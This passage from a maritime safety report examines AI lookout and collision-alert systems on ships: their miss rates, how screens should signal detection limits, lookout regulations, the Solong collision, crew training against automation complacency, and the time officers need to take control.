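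The earlier example of 1,000 dangerous contacts shows how much an announcement can help. The system missed 18 of the 900 contacts in clear daylight and 32 of the 100 in fog or darkness. If it announces that fog and darkness are outside its domain, the officer is warned about the conditions in which 32 of its 50 misses occur. Suppose an officer relying on the alerts misses half of the contacts that the system misses, but after an announcement searches properly and misses only 11% of them, the unaided rate in fog or darkness. Without the announcement, the officer would miss 25 of the 50, plus about one contact that did get an alert, or about 26 in all. With it, the officer would miss about 13.5: 9 in clear daylight, 3.5 in fog or darkness, and the one that got an alert. An officer without the system would miss 20, so in this example the system helps only if it makes the announcement.

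The 11% is probably optimistic for contacts the camera has missed. With about 10 misses elsewhere, the total stays below 20 if the officer finds more than about 69% of the 32 contacts in fog or darkness.

The system still gives no warning about the other 18 misses, and officers may become more confident on clear days because they see no limitation message. A system can also measure only the conditions that someone thought to specify. A manufacturer may set limits for fog and waves but overlook a low winter sun or a local type of boat that was missing from the training images. Software can look for pictures that differ from its training images, but an unfamiliar boat a few pixels wide may not make the whole picture look unusual.

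If the domain is drawn so narrowly that it excludes every night, the message will be on for much of the voyage, and officers may stop noticing it. Distinguishing a moonlit night with good visibility from a dark, rainy one would be more useful, if trials show that the system performs differently in those conditions.

### Stating uncertainty

Software can also report a confidence score for each contact. A score of 0.7 is meaningful if about 70% of the contacts with that score turn out to be boats. An owner can check this against logged contacts that the crew later identified, but needs to do so separately for different conditions, because a score that is accurate in sunshine may be far too high or too low in haze.

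Reporting uncertainty can reveal some missed boats that scored just below the cut-off, such as the one that scored 0.4, if the system shows them silently, like "possible" alerts. But a boat that the software never separated from the background has no score, so the system cannot report uncertainty about it.

For small boats, the system can display its detection range instead of its confidence about a particular object. Suppose a zoom camera can detect a 4.7-metre boat at 3.8 km (about 2 nautical miles) in good conditions. If haze reduces this to 1 nautical mile, the screen can show the smaller range. The manufacturer would have to measure the range in trials with small boats, because a distant container ship can remain visible long after small boats have disappeared.

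Uncertainty can also come from old data. Suppose the last reliable position for the fishing boat is three minutes old. At 8 knots, the boat has travelled 0.4 miles since then, almost the half-mile distance that triggers an alert. With a single alert level, the system would have to give either a confident alarm based on poor data or a weak one for a potentially serious danger.

In a simulation for shore traffic control, Miller and Durlik (2026) separate the estimated danger from how strong a warning the data can support. On a ship's bridge, an alert using this idea might read "collision course, position 3 minutes old". The officer would learn that the danger may be serious and that the first task is to find the other boat again.

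A system that limits the strength of its warnings when the data are poor could give weaker warnings when the officer most needs help, because data are often poor in fog. Such a system should also report the poor data as a separate problem.

### When collision advice is unreliable

Some systems also recommend a change of course or speed. Their advice can be unreliable even when every sensor works, because the collision regulations leave much to judgement. Rule 8 of COLREG requires action to avoid a collision to be positive, taken in ample time and consistent with good seamanship. Software has to turn these requirements into distances and times.

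Weber, Aylward and colleagues (2022), in *Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation*, studied a system from the marine technology company Wärtsilä that suggests manoeuvres. Nineteen Swedish navigators took part in simulator exercises with and without the system, in three traffic situations involving three ships each. They saw it as an advisory tool that helped them picture how traffic might develop. Its suggestions depend on the operator's settings, including the closest distance and the time allowed, so two officers using different settings can receive different advice about the same traffic.

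Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Identification of Complex Multi-Vessel Encounter Scenarios and Collision Avoidance Decision Modeling*, point out that COLREG does not clearly define encounters between several vessels. For example, a ship may have to give way to a vessel on its starboard side while the rules also expect it to hold its course and speed for one on its port side. Research software does not always follow even the clearer rules. Weber and colleagues cite a review of AI for collision avoidance in which only 48% of the studies complied with COLREG.

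A system can easily detect that it is dealing with more than one other vessel. If its manufacturer has tested the advice only for encounters between two ships, the system should withdraw its recommendation when a third becomes relevant and tell the officer why, since leaving the old recommendation on the screen would be worse than giving none.

Missed contacts are harder to deal with because a recommended turn looks the same whether the system has detected all the nearby vessels or all but one. If the camera misses a fishing boat to starboard, a turn to starboard to avoid a ferry may take the ship towards the boat. The system should therefore list the contacts its advice is based on and mark any direction in which its sensors detect poorly. The officer can then look along the new course before turning.

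### What the screen should show when nothing is detected

An empty screen can mean that there are no boats nearby, that the system has missed one, or that the camera stopped working an hour ago. The officer needs to be able to tell at least when the camera has failed.

"Clear" is the wrong message because it describes the sea, and the system can report only what it has detected. The word may also discourage officers from looking. In the pilot study by Bernstein and colleagues, radiologists missed far more cancers when a simulated AI had labelled the X-rays normal.

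"Nothing detected" is accurate, but how far the crew can rely on it depends on the conditions. In the example above, the system misses 2% of dangerous contacts in clear daylight and 32% in fog or darkness. If such contacts are equally common in both, a "nothing detected" message is about 16 times as likely to mean a missed contact in fog or darkness. The message should therefore include what size of boat the system can currently detect and at what range.

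The system should display "Cannot see" when data stop arriving, when conditions leave the design domain, or when it still works but can no longer warn the officer in time. The ship in the running example needs four minutes to turn clear, and it closes with the fishing boat at 14.4 knots, so it has to detect the boat at least 0.96 miles away. If haze cuts the detection range to half a mile, "nothing detected" is still true but useless for avoiding that boat. The minimum detection range should be longer for faster traffic.

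| Situation | Possible message |
|---|---|
| Good visibility, no contacts | Nothing detected: small boats within 2 miles |
| Light haze, no contacts | Nothing detected: small boats within 1.2 miles |
| Sun glare to the west | Cannot see: 250° to 280° |
| Detection range below 1 mile | Cannot see small boats in time |
| Camera failure | Cannot see: no picture since 02:14 |

The display should revert to "cannot see" unless the software renews the other message every few seconds. If the software crashes, the message changes without anyone having to detect the crash. *Royal Majesty*'s console, by contrast, showed a normal track until it received a signal it was programmed to treat as a failure.

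When the system changes to "cannot see", it also needs to make a sound if the officer may be relying on it. After the grounding, the NTSB wanted critical alarms to continue until someone silenced them. That is reasonable for the loss of the whole camera system. But an alarm every time the sun moved into one camera's view would add to the alarms officers already ignore, so a silent mark over the affected sector would be better.

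An owner can test the wording in a simulator by recording how often officers look out of the window with each message and with the system switched off. If they look out much less often when the message is "nothing detected" than when the system is off, they are probably reading it as "clear", and better wording alone may not make them look out more often.

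## Organising the watch and training officers to check

A well-worded screen message won't make an officer look out of the window if other work fills the watch or the officer has never seen the system fail. Owners can assign checks to particular people at particular times and train officers on failures they will rarely meet at sea. International rules already set minimum requirements for the watch.

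### What the rules require

Rule 5 of COLREG requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times, "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means" that suit the conditions. The purpose is to fully assess the situation and the risk of collision. An officer who waits for alerts is not keeping a proper lookout, because nobody is watching by sight. Ignoring a working AI alert system may also fall short of the rule, since the system is one of the available means.

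The STCW Code contains the detailed standards under the STCW Convention. In a passage quoted by the Maritime Disciplinary Court of the Netherlands, the Code also requires that the lookout be able to give the task full attention and have no other duties that could interfere with it. The person steering doesn't count as the lookout, except on small ships with a clear all-round view from the wheel.

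The officer of the watch may be the sole lookout only in daylight. On each occasion, someone must first assess the situation, including weather, visibility, traffic and nearby dangers, and establish without doubt that a sole lookout is safe. Help must also be immediately available if anything changes. After dark, the ship needs a second person on lookout, even if it has a camera system.

In chapter 14.3 of the MASS Code, IMO says that watchkeeping duties on ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions should be designed to "maintain operational attentiveness". The Code doesn't define this phrase or give a way to measure it, but it makes attentiveness part of how the owner designs the watch, which is more useful than telling officers to concentrate. An owner could make the principle testable by specifying how often someone searches the horizon and what they should be able to report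 afterwards. An owner whose AI lookout only gives advice could do the same.

### The bridge watch alarm

The Bridge Navigational Watch Alarm System, or watch alarm, checks that someone on the bridge is still able to respond. Under IMO's performance standard, it stays quiet for a set interval of 3 to 12 minutes. If the officer doesn't reset it by then, a light flashes on the bridge. After 15 seconds an alarm sounds there, and after another 15 seconds it sounds where the master or a backup officer can hear it. About 90 seconds later it alerts other crew members.

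At 16 knots, a ship whose officer falls asleep just after resetting the alarm travels 3.3 miles before the alarm reaches the backup officer if the interval is 12 minutes, and 0.9 miles if it is 3 minutes.

SOLAS requires the alarm to be in operation whenever the ship is under way at sea, but officers sometimes switch it off. In one case before the Maritime Disciplinary Court of the Netherlands, an officer admitted being drunk and alone on the bridge, with the alarm off and the lookout in bed. In another Dutch case, an inspector told the court that alarms from the electronic chart are no replacement, though some officers may assume that other equipment will wake them.

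David McFarlane, a marine safety consultant, has suggested that the watch alarm should start automatically when a ship leaves port. *Human watchkeepers under microscope* (Bensalhia, 2025) reports his estimate that this change would take four to ten years to pass through IMO. Meanwhile, an owner can have the ship record each time someone switches the alarm off and send that record ashore.

Even a working watch alarm shows only that someone responded. An officer can reset it while talking or reading, without looking at the sea. IMO's standard partly addresses this by allowing resets only from places on the bridge with a proper view outside. An owner can go a little further by telling officers to reset the alarm at the end of each search of the horizon.

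### The collision of Solong with Stena Immaculate

On 10 March 2025, the container ship *Solong* hit the tanker *Stena Immaculate*, which was anchored near the Humber Estuary in England with about 220,000 barrels of aviation fuel on board. The fuel caught fire, and Mark Pernia, an able seaman on *Solong*, died. The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) published the basic facts the following month.

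According to MAIB's *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2025), *Solong*'s master had been alone on watch since 07:00 when the ship struck a tanker at 09:47, at about 16 knots. Neither ship had a dedicated lookout on the bridge. Visibility in the area was patchy, ranging from a quarter of a mile to 2 miles.

The interim report does not cover the alarms, but the master's criminal trial did. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brought the case, reports in *North Sea boat crash captain convicted over ‘exceptionally bad’ negligence* (2026) that the radar alerts were working, the tanker was visible on the ship's systems for more than 30 minutes, and the master had disabled the watch alarm. The CPS says the master did nothing "despite multiple warnings", but does not say whether those warnings made a sound or only appeared on a screen.

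A jury convicted the master, Vladimir Motin, of gross negligence manslaughter. The judge then concluded that Motin had probably stopped keeping any proper lookout at about 09:00 (Baker, 2026, *R v Vladimir Motin*). The chief engineer and the cook spent 20 to 30 minutes on the bridge during this period.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:00 | The master takes over the watch, alone |
| About 09:00 | The master probably stops keeping a proper lookout |
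| About 09:10 | *Solong*'s radar first picks up the tanker |
| About 09:17 | The tanker is 8 miles ahead |
| About 09:35 | The tanker becomes visible to the eye, on the prosecution's account |
| 09:47 | *Solong* hits the tanker |

The master instead described watching the tanker from 8 miles away, planning to turn at 1 mile and then failing to switch the autopilot to manual steering. The judge found this highly implausible. For a full minute after the impact, the master did nothing except pull back the throttle, which fits someone taken by surprise. The judge's version is a finding about what was more likely, made for sentencing. MAIB's full investigation has a wider scope.

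The accounts also conflict on visibility. At 16 knots, the master would have had to see the tanker at 3.2 miles to have 12 minutes' warning, which is further than MAIB's upper figure of 2 miles. At 2 miles he would have had seven and a half minutes, and at a quarter of a mile less than one. The Maritime Executive's *Manslaughter Conviction of Captain for Seafarer's Death in Stena Allision* reports the master's claim that visibility was good enough to do without a lookout. If MAIB's range applied to the ship's route, doing without one would have been very hard to justify under the STCW conditions.

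In his sentencing remarks, Baker said that the master had routinely and knowingly sailed without the watch alarm, but made no finding that it would have prevented the collision. That caution seems right, because the master was on the bridge, had company for part of the time and could have pressed a button every few minutes without looking ahead.

*Solong*'s equipment had detected the tanker, so this was not a silent miss. In the risk formula, it belongs with $r$, the dangers that an officer misses after the system has found them. A better detector would have made little difference unless its alert had also reached someone else. Passing unanswered alerts to the master's cabin would also have failed, because the master was the person on watch and the cabin was presumably empty. The system needs a record of who is on watch so that it can call a different officer.

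### Should the officer or the system search first?

An owner who wants the officer to keep looking has to decide how to combine the officer's search with the system's. The officer can look first and then check what they found against the system's list of contacts. The officer and the system can search at the same time, with the list always on the screen. Or the officer can look only when the system gives an alert.

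The example of 1,000 dangerous contacts roughly estimates the misses under each arrangement. The system misses 50 contacts, and an unaided officer would miss 20, including 10 of those 50. The upper figure for the parallel arrangement assumes that officers' miss rates rise as much as radiologists' did in the breast-screening studies. The workload figures assume ten one-minute searches an hour, plus three two-minute comparisons when the officer looks first.

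| Arrangement | Officer's time per hour | Contacts missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Look first, then compare | 16 minutes | About 11, if the officer stays vigilant |
| Work in parallel | 10 minutes | About 11 to 26 |
| Look only when alerted | Under a minute | About 51 |
| No system | 10 minutes | 20 |

Medical imaging provides the best evidence on whether to search before or after seeing the software's marks. Beyer and colleagues (2007) asked four radiologists to look for small growths in 50 chest scans, with software that marks suspicious spots. When the marks were visible from the start, the radiologists found 68% of growths 4 mm across, no more than they found without the software. When they searched first and saw the marks afterwards, they found 75%. Searching first took 337 seconds per scan, compared with 274 with the marks showing throughout and 294 without the software.

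The software either saved time or improved detection, depending on when the radiologists saw its output. They always did the parallel session first and the other one weeks later, so familiarity could explain some of the improvement. Scans also don't move, unlike boats. No comparable trial on ships seems to exist.

Looking first has a further advantage at sea. The officer can list every vessel, not only the dangerous ones, and so gets regular practice at finding things. The ship in the earlier example meets 2,000 contacts a month, or nearly three an hour, so an officer who searches ten times an hour would find a new vessel in roughly one search in four. Only four of the month's contacts are dangerous, and about one search in 45,000 would find a dangerous one that the system had missed. Most of the vessels found will be large and well lit, so it is uncertain whether the habit carries over to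 small, dark boats.

Covering the system's list of contacts might breach Rule 5 if the system is an available means of keeping a lookout. The owner can reduce this risk by delaying only the list. Alerts should still sound at their normal time, and the officer should be free to uncover the list whenever in doubt. The list should stay uncovered in fog or heavy traffic.

Looking out only when alerted clearly conflicts with the current Rule 5. The closest serious proposal to this comes from Kalevi Tervo of ABB, which develops electronic lookouts. In MarineLink's *Time to Rethink Watchkeeping* (2026), Tervo calls good weather on the open sea an "automation sweet spot", because crews get bored or tired there and the bridge could be left unattended under certain conditions.

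The arithmetic partly supports this idea. If a tired officer in mid-ocean misses 10% of dangerous contacts, a system with no human backup would do better if it missed less than about 9.9%. But a tired officer alone is a poor comparison, since the rules already require a second person at night. The owner would also need to know how often the system misses small boats on the open sea, where there are few other vessels to reveal its mistakes.

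### One hour of a night watch

The following plan is for a cargo ship on autopilot at 12 knots, in light traffic off a coast on a clear night. An officer and a lookout are on the bridge. The lookout searches continuously and reports every light. The AI alert system's list of contacts stays covered except during comparisons, but its alerts sound as usual.

| Time | Assigned checks |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | The officer reads the system's status and detection range, confirms that the watch alarm is on with a 6-minute interval, and searches the horizon |
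| 02:06 | The officer searches the horizon |
| 02:12 | The officer searches, then compares with the lookout and the system |
| 02:18 | The officer searches the horizon |
| 02:24 | The officer searches, then takes two compass bearings of one vessel three minutes apart and judges whether it will pass clear, before reading the radar's answer |
| 02:30 | The officer searches and compares; the lookout moves to the other side of the bridge |
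| 02:36 | The officer searches, then checks the ship's position by radar distance from a headland |
| 02:42 | The officer searches the horizon |
| 02:48 | The officer searches and compares |
| 02:54 | The officer searches, then logs every contact that only the crew or only the system found |

In each comparison, the lookout reports first, so that the officer's answer doesn't influence the lookout's. The officer then adds anything found by eye or radar before uncovering the system's list. If the system has a contact that neither person reported, both look along its bearing until they find it or have good reason to rule it out. If they have found a vessel that the system missed, they log the miss, which would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

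The searches and comparisons take 16 minutes, and the other checks perhaps 6 more. That leaves 38 minutes for navigation, the radio and traffic. Paperwork that can wait should move to another time of day, because the plan will fail if the officer has to choose between a search and an overdue form.

The six-minute interval suits a boat that is visible for 8 minutes before the ship has to turn. The officer will search at least once in those 8 minutes, with a one-in-three chance of a second search. If each search has an 80% chance of success and the searches are independent, the officer misses the boat about 15% of the time. The interval is much too long for a boat that comes into view less than four minutes before the turn, so the officer has to rely on the lookout and the system to find it in time.

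The lookout has the hardest job in the plan, because a watch usually lasts four hours and the vigilance experiments suggest people can sustain attention for only about half an hour. Reporting every light, hearing the result of each comparison and changing position may help, but an owner should test whether they do. When visibility worsens, the officer should call the master and an extra lookout, and searches should become more frequent.

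### Do ships need digital watchkeepers?

A plan like this assumes that people can monitor well if their work supports it, an assumption MAIB's chief inspector has questioned. In the branch's annual report for 2024, reproduced in IIMS's *UK MAIB Annual Report 2024 published* (2025), the inspector wrote that humans "do not make good monitors" and will find other things to do if they have too little stimulation. The inspector added that recent collisions, including *Solong*'s, indicated a need to "radically rethink" the role of human watchkeepers.

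MAIB did not say in its statement that software should replace people. Unlike MAIB, the companies that have taken up the argument have products to sell. Zelim's chief executive, Sam Mayall, responded by recommending AI cameras and real-time alerts, which Zelim makes. Robosys Automation sells autonomous navigation software, and Anschütz has developed an automatic collision avoidance system.

The evidence from Anschütz and Robosys is limited. Anschütz reports that its system performed excellently in more than 250 collision scenarios, but MarineLink gives no miss rate. Robosys had people in a simulator guess whether its software or another person had set each course, and the software's choices fell in the middle of the human range. This may build trust, as the company hopes, but it doesn't show how often the software fails to detect a boat.

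Others present the technology as support for skilled officers. One is Torsten Pedersen, a customer of Orca AI who introduced its system on 100 ships at Seaspan and now runs ship management for the container line CMA CGM's own fleet. Another is Yarden Gross, who says there will always be a human in the loop. Gross is the chief executive of Orca AI, so both sides of this debate include companies with products to sell.

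The risk formula suggests that an officer who misses 10% of dangerous contacts gains more from a system that finds 95% of them than an officer who misses 2% does, provided that both respond to alerts. This casts doubt on Pedersen's argument, in The Maritime Executive's *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill*, that owners will get no benefit if they crew their ships with people who are merely content to be on board. Pedersen could still be right if unmotivated officers also ignore alerts, and the *Solong* case shows that an officer can overlook a danger that the ship's own equipment is displaying.

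Seaspan's managers used recorded data to give captains feedback on how they handled arrivals and departures, and reportedly saw immediate improvements in safety. The article gives no figures for these improvements. Because the coaching took place after the event, it is also little evidence of whether an officer will notice a boat that the system has missed.

Some of the collisions behind the call for a rethink also had causes that a better lookout would not have fixed. Five people died when *Verity* and *Polesie* collided off Germany in 2023. According to Baird Maritime's *MAIB publishes report on deadly collision between two cargo ships*, the watchkeepers on both ships had been willing to pass too close, and their attempts to avoid the collision were neither positive nor made in ample time. Software that detected the other ship sooner would not have changed what distance those officers considered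 acceptable.

Douglas Owen, a human factors consultant who worked with Tervo on a research project, makes a strong argument for keeping a human lookout. When a problem absorbs the officer's attention, a good lookout notices and does more to compensate. Owen thinks a digital crew member would have to be very sophisticated to do that. Tervo himself says human lookouts do undocumented tasks and use their initiative.

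Chief inspector Moll's doubts also apply to digital watchkeepers, since an owner can't rely on a bored officer to catch what an AI lookout misses. In the same statement, Moll warns that people can be reluctant to use functions that would alert them to problems, so they may switch the new system off. In an article for World Maritime Day, Moll asks whether seafarers have been trained to use the tools they need for their jobs.

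### Practising with automation that fails

Telling officers that a system can fail has less effect than letting them see it fail. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with software that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. All of them learned that the software could be wrong, but only half saw it make wrong diagnoses during training. The researchers then counted how many relevant readings each person checked before accepting a recommendation.

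People who had seen the system fail in training checked more readings, although people generally still checked less than they needed to. Those who later followed a wrong recommendation had tended to check the least. The researchers measured checking directly, which is better evidence than a questionnaire about trust.

The kind of failure people experience in training also matters. In *Experience of Automation Failures in Training* (2016), Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a similar simulation. Depending on the group, the software worked perfectly, gave wrong diagnoses or failed to detect faults. A week later, everyone faced both kinds of failure in a three-hour test. People who had trained with missed faults were especially likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. The groups trusted the software to different degrees after training, but those differences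 disappeared during the test.

Officers trained only on cases where an AI lookout misses a boat could still be too ready to believe it when it wrongly predicts another ship's course. Training should include both kinds of error, along with false alarms. It also needs repeating, because a few weeks of reliable service may undo the effect of a single simulator session in which the system fails.

More checking doesn't guarantee that the person notices what is wrong. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that some people followed wrong advice after skipping part of the check. Others saw the contradictory information and discounted it, or looked at it without taking it in. An instructor should therefore record where trainees looked and also ask them what they saw.

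Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tried several ways to stop people from missing targets that seldom appear, and most failed. One that worked was a short practice session in which targets were common and people learned immediately whether they were right. They then kept searching well when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped.

A crew could copy this by showing the officer ten minutes of recorded night scenes before a watch, with a small boat in half of them. The officer should finish at least half an hour before going to the bridge, because a bright screen spoils night vision. It is unknown whether the benefit would last through a four-hour watch.

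### Periods without the system

Officers can also practise by temporarily doing the system's job themselves. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*. People flew a simulator while an automated routine monitored the engines, and they caught few of the routine's failures in the first 40 minutes. Some of them then monitored the engines themselves for 10 minutes. After the automation resumed, this group caught significantly more failures than people who had used the automation throughout.

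On a ship, such a period adds few misses. If the officer works without alerts for 10 minutes of a four-hour watch, or about 4% of the time, the expected number of misses in the example above rises from 11 to about 11.4 per 1,000 contacts. The practice offsets this increase if, during the rest of the watch, it lowers the officer's miss rate by only 0.8 percentage points on contacts that the system misses.

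Rule 5 makes it doubtful that an officer should switch off a working aid completely, even if the arithmetic supports doing so. A cautious version of the exercise would withhold the list and the lower-priority warnings but still sound alarms when little time remains. It should be done in daylight, in good visibility and with few other ships nearby. Taking compass bearings, as in the sample hour, is a smaller exercise of the same kind and maintains an officer's ability to judge a crossing vessel without a computer.

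### Drills with conflicting evidence

Officers also need to practise what to do when evidence contradicts the system. Tsipursky proposed an exercise for this in *A Bridge Crew's AI Alert Must Become a Judgment Drill* (November 2026). An AI assistant gives a reassuring summary, and the instructor then supplies a conflicting observation from a separate source. The trainee has to explain the discrepancy before deciding which to believe.

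Tsipursky suggests that the instructor examine four things and leaves the scenario to qualified mariners. Suppose the screen shows "Nothing detected: small boats within 2 miles", and the lookout reports a faint white light slightly to starboard. A good answer might be as follows.

1. **What does the summary claim?** The system has detected no small boat within 2 miles. It does not follow that there is none, and the light may be further away.
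2. **What would confirm or contradict it?** The officer can take compass bearings of the light, search for it with binoculars and switch the radar to a shorter range.
3. **What remains unknown?** The officer doesn't yet know how far away the light is, what is carrying it or which way it is moving.
4. **When should the master know?** The ship's procedures should settle this in advance. They might require a call if the bearing stays steady for three minutes, since a steady bearing suggests a collision course.

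The second officer of *Royal Majesty*, who acknowledged the lookouts' reports but did not act on them, could have benefited from this practice. Ordinary software training, which teaches officers to find an alert on a screen, would not have helped.

Tsipursky offers no trial results for the proposal, and the closest support comes from experiments with different tasks. The instructor also gives the trainee the conflicting observation, but nobody does so when the system misses a boat and gives no alert. Some exercises should therefore include a boat that the system does not flag and the instructor does not mention, so that the trainee has to find it.

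The AI's summary should also be right in some of the exercises, with the conflicting observation turning out to be a star or a reflection. If the AI is wrong in every exercise, trainees will soon learn to score perfectly by rejecting its summary without thinking.

### Test targets on a live bridge or in a simulator

Officers in a simulator know they are taking part in an exercise. An owner might therefore prefer to plant test targets during real watches, but this is riskier than the similar practice in airport security, where images of weapons are inserted into X-rays of real bags and the screener is told afterwards. The screener can stop the conveyor belt to check, whereas a ship at 12 knots travels a fifth of a nautical mile every minute, and the officer may turn to avoid a boat that doesn't exist while a real ferry is close by.

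Test targets would also quickly outnumber real ones. The ship in the earlier example meets about four dangerous contacts a month. One planted target in each four-hour watch would add 180 a month, so 98% of the apparent dangers would be tests. Even with one planted target a week, about half would be tests. An officer who suspects a test may respond slowly to a real boat.

A false contact on the screen can test only how officers respond to alerts. To test whether they notice what the system has missed, the owner needs a real object on the water that the system doesn't show. A crewed test boat would work, but it would be expensive and put its crew in some danger.

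The comparisons in the sample hour are a safer way to test the crew. The officer and lookout search with the list covered, so every ordinary vessel can serve as a test. An officer on watch for eight hours a day would meet about 22 of these vessels, and the log would record how many the crew found unaided. The system would still give an alert if a vessel became dangerous.

These records can show whether a crew is searching at all, and whether its searching is getting worse. They can't show much about small, unlit boats, since there will be few of these and the system may not list them either. The simulator is better for exercises with such boats, and for any exercise in which a mistake would lead to a collision. It can also present the same boat to every officer, in the same light and at the same distance.

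Live records are useful only if officers search honestly. An officer who expects a poor score to harm their career can uncover the list before searching and then report everything on it. The owner should use the results for training, keep them out of disciplinary files and log when the officer uncovers the list.

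## Giving officers enough time to take control

An officer who notices a boat that the AI alert system has missed still has to reach the controls, work out what is happening and turn the ship. Having enough time to do this depends largely on whether the system or the officer detected the danger first.

### Handover and takeover

In a handover, the system detects a problem and alerts the officer to take control. A good alert also gives the direction of the danger and the time remaining. In a takeover, the officer initiates the transfer after detecting a problem, and has to work out the direction of the danger and the time remaining unaided.

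After a silent miss, the officer always has to take over. The system can't alert the officer to a boat it hasn't detected, and the longer the officer takes to notice the boat, the less time is left to respond.

If the AI lookout only advises, the officer is formally in control throughout. But the autopilot is usually steering, so the officer still has to switch to manual steering or set a new course. For timing purposes, an alert works like a request for a handover. If the AI misses a boat, the officer has to take over without an alert.

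Handovers are easier to test because timing can start when the request appears. But an owner who tests only handovers will get a response time that excludes how long the officer takes to notice a problem, which may be the longest part.

### A time budget for two ships meeting head-on

Two ships are heading straight for each other at 15 knots each, so the distance between them shrinks by half a nautical mile every minute. Suppose one of them must start its turn by the time they are 1 mile apart, and the other does nothing. If the officer notices the other ship at distance $D$ miles, the time left before the turn must start is

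$$t = \frac{D - 1}{0.5} \text{ minutes}$$

| Distance when noticed | Time until the turn must start |
|---|---|
| 6 miles | 10 minutes |
| 3 miles | 4 minutes |
| 1.5 miles | 1 minute |

Halving the distance from 6 miles to 3 cuts the officer's time to take control by more than half, because the last mile is reserved for the turn. Halving it again, to 1.5 miles, leaves a tenth of the original time.

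The officer has to go through five stages: noticing, reaching the controls, understanding, deciding and manoeuvring. In the following example, the other ship becomes visible at 6 miles, the system misses it, and the officer is working at the back of the bridge. The times in the example are assumptions.

| Stage | Time taken | Distance at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the ship | 5 min | 3.5 miles |
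| Reaching the controls | 10 s | 3.4 miles |
| Understanding the situation | 1 min | 2.9 miles |
| Deciding what to do | 30 s | 2.7 miles |
| Manoeuvring | Must start by 1 mile | |

The officer starts the turn with 3 minutes and 20 seconds to spare. An alert at 6 miles would have increased that margin to 8 minutes and 20 seconds. Practice might save half a minute on understanding and deciding, but in this example noticing takes three times as long as the next three stages combined.

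The middle stages take 1 minute and 40 seconds, so the officer has to notice the ship within 8 minutes and 20 seconds. Suppose the officer searches the horizon every six minutes, as in the sample watch, without a lookout, and each search has an independent 80% chance of success. The officer then notices the ship within the ten minutes about 91% of the time, but early enough to complete the other stages only about 86% of the time. In about 5% of cases, the officer sees the ship but turns too late. A trial that recorded only whether the officer noticed the ship would count these cases as successes.

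The same correction applies to the fishing boat in the running example. The ship needs four minutes to turn clear of it, so the minimum detection range was 0.96 miles. That range leaves the officer no time to respond to an alert. Adding 1 minute and 40 seconds for that response raises the minimum to about 1.4 miles. A system that can detect small boats only within 1.2 miles should therefore already be displaying "cannot see small boats in time".

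Slowing down in advance gives officers more extra time to avoid an anchored vessel than an oncoming one. If visibility is 1.5 miles, a ship doing 15 knots has 2 minutes before it must turn to avoid an anchored vessel, and at 7.5 knots it has 4 minutes. If the other ship is approaching head-on at 15 knots, the same reduction in speed increases the time from 60 seconds to only 80, because most of the closing speed now comes from the other ship.

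### Experiments with 20 or 60 seconds

In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (2024), Veitch, Alsos and colleagues tested 32 people in a simulated shore control centre. Half were qualified navigators and half were regular video game players. Each participant completed a handover and then a takeover. The researchers varied the time available (20 or 60 seconds), the number of vessels (one or three), the time spent watching beforehand (5 or 30 minutes), and whether participants had a decision support system.

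People performed worse with less time, with three vessels and without decision support. Watching for 30 minutes affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. Neither navigators nor gamers did better overall. Everyone did the handover first, so practice could have hidden some of the takeover's extra difficulty.

*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) describes the collisions in more detail, apparently from the same experiment. The vessel was a simulated copy of milliAmpere2, an 8.4-metre passenger ferry designed to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim, Norway. The simulated ferry travelled at 3 knots among 7-metre boats doing about 5 knots. When one boat came within 40 metres, the ferry stopped to let it pass. This left the ferry in the path of a second boat, which would hit it unless the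 operator intervened. At 5 knots, the second boat was about 150 metres away 60 seconds before the collision and about 50 metres away 20 seconds before it.

The boats collided before the operator took control in ten sessions, and after the operator took control in three more. The time available had the largest effect on performance, followed by the complexity of the task and whether the system asked the operator to take control. In the researchers' statistical model, operators with the more complex task took control too late 31% of the time.

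The complex task combined three ferries with heavier traffic, 15 boats instead of fewer than ten, so the results can't separate the two effects or establish that nobody should supervise three ferries. Participants also had to keep watching the screens, and the analysis excluded failure to watch. On a real bridge, an officer doing paperwork could easily lose more than 60 seconds before looking up.

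An operator with several ships may also have to handle two problems at once. Suppose each of three ships needs help once in a four-hour watch, at a random time, and each problem takes ten minutes to handle. The chance that one ship will need help while the operator is still busy with another is then about 23% per watch. If fog reaches all three ships together, they will tend to need help at the same time, and overlaps will be much more likely. IMO recognises part of this problem in the MASS Code, which says that adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may require a review of the assumptions behind the approval.

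### Three minutes to reach the bridge

According to *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025), the first results of an experiment on highly automated inland vessels (Shyshova and colleagues, 2024) suggest that people need more than 20 seconds to take control even in simplified scenarios. If that holds for the canal ferry, the shorter time in the Norwegian experiment was not enough for many people to respond, however attentive they were.

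Captains at sea report much longer times. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues asked 47 qualified masters about occasions when a junior officer had called them to the bridge. For the master, such a call resembles a request for help from an autonomous ship, because the ship had been running without them until then.

On average, the masters estimated that they needed 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes in routine circumstances to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. Some gave much longer times, up to 10 minutes for an emergency. Experience made almost no difference to the estimates.

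| | Most recent emergency | Most stressful emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach the bridge and understand | 3.2 min | 3.1 min |
| Total time available | 10.3 min | 8.1 min |
| Time left to decide and act | 7.1 min | 5.0 min |

The last row is the difference between the two averages, so it overstates the margin for officers slower than average. A ship that needs four minutes to turn clear would use most of the five minutes left in the stressful case.

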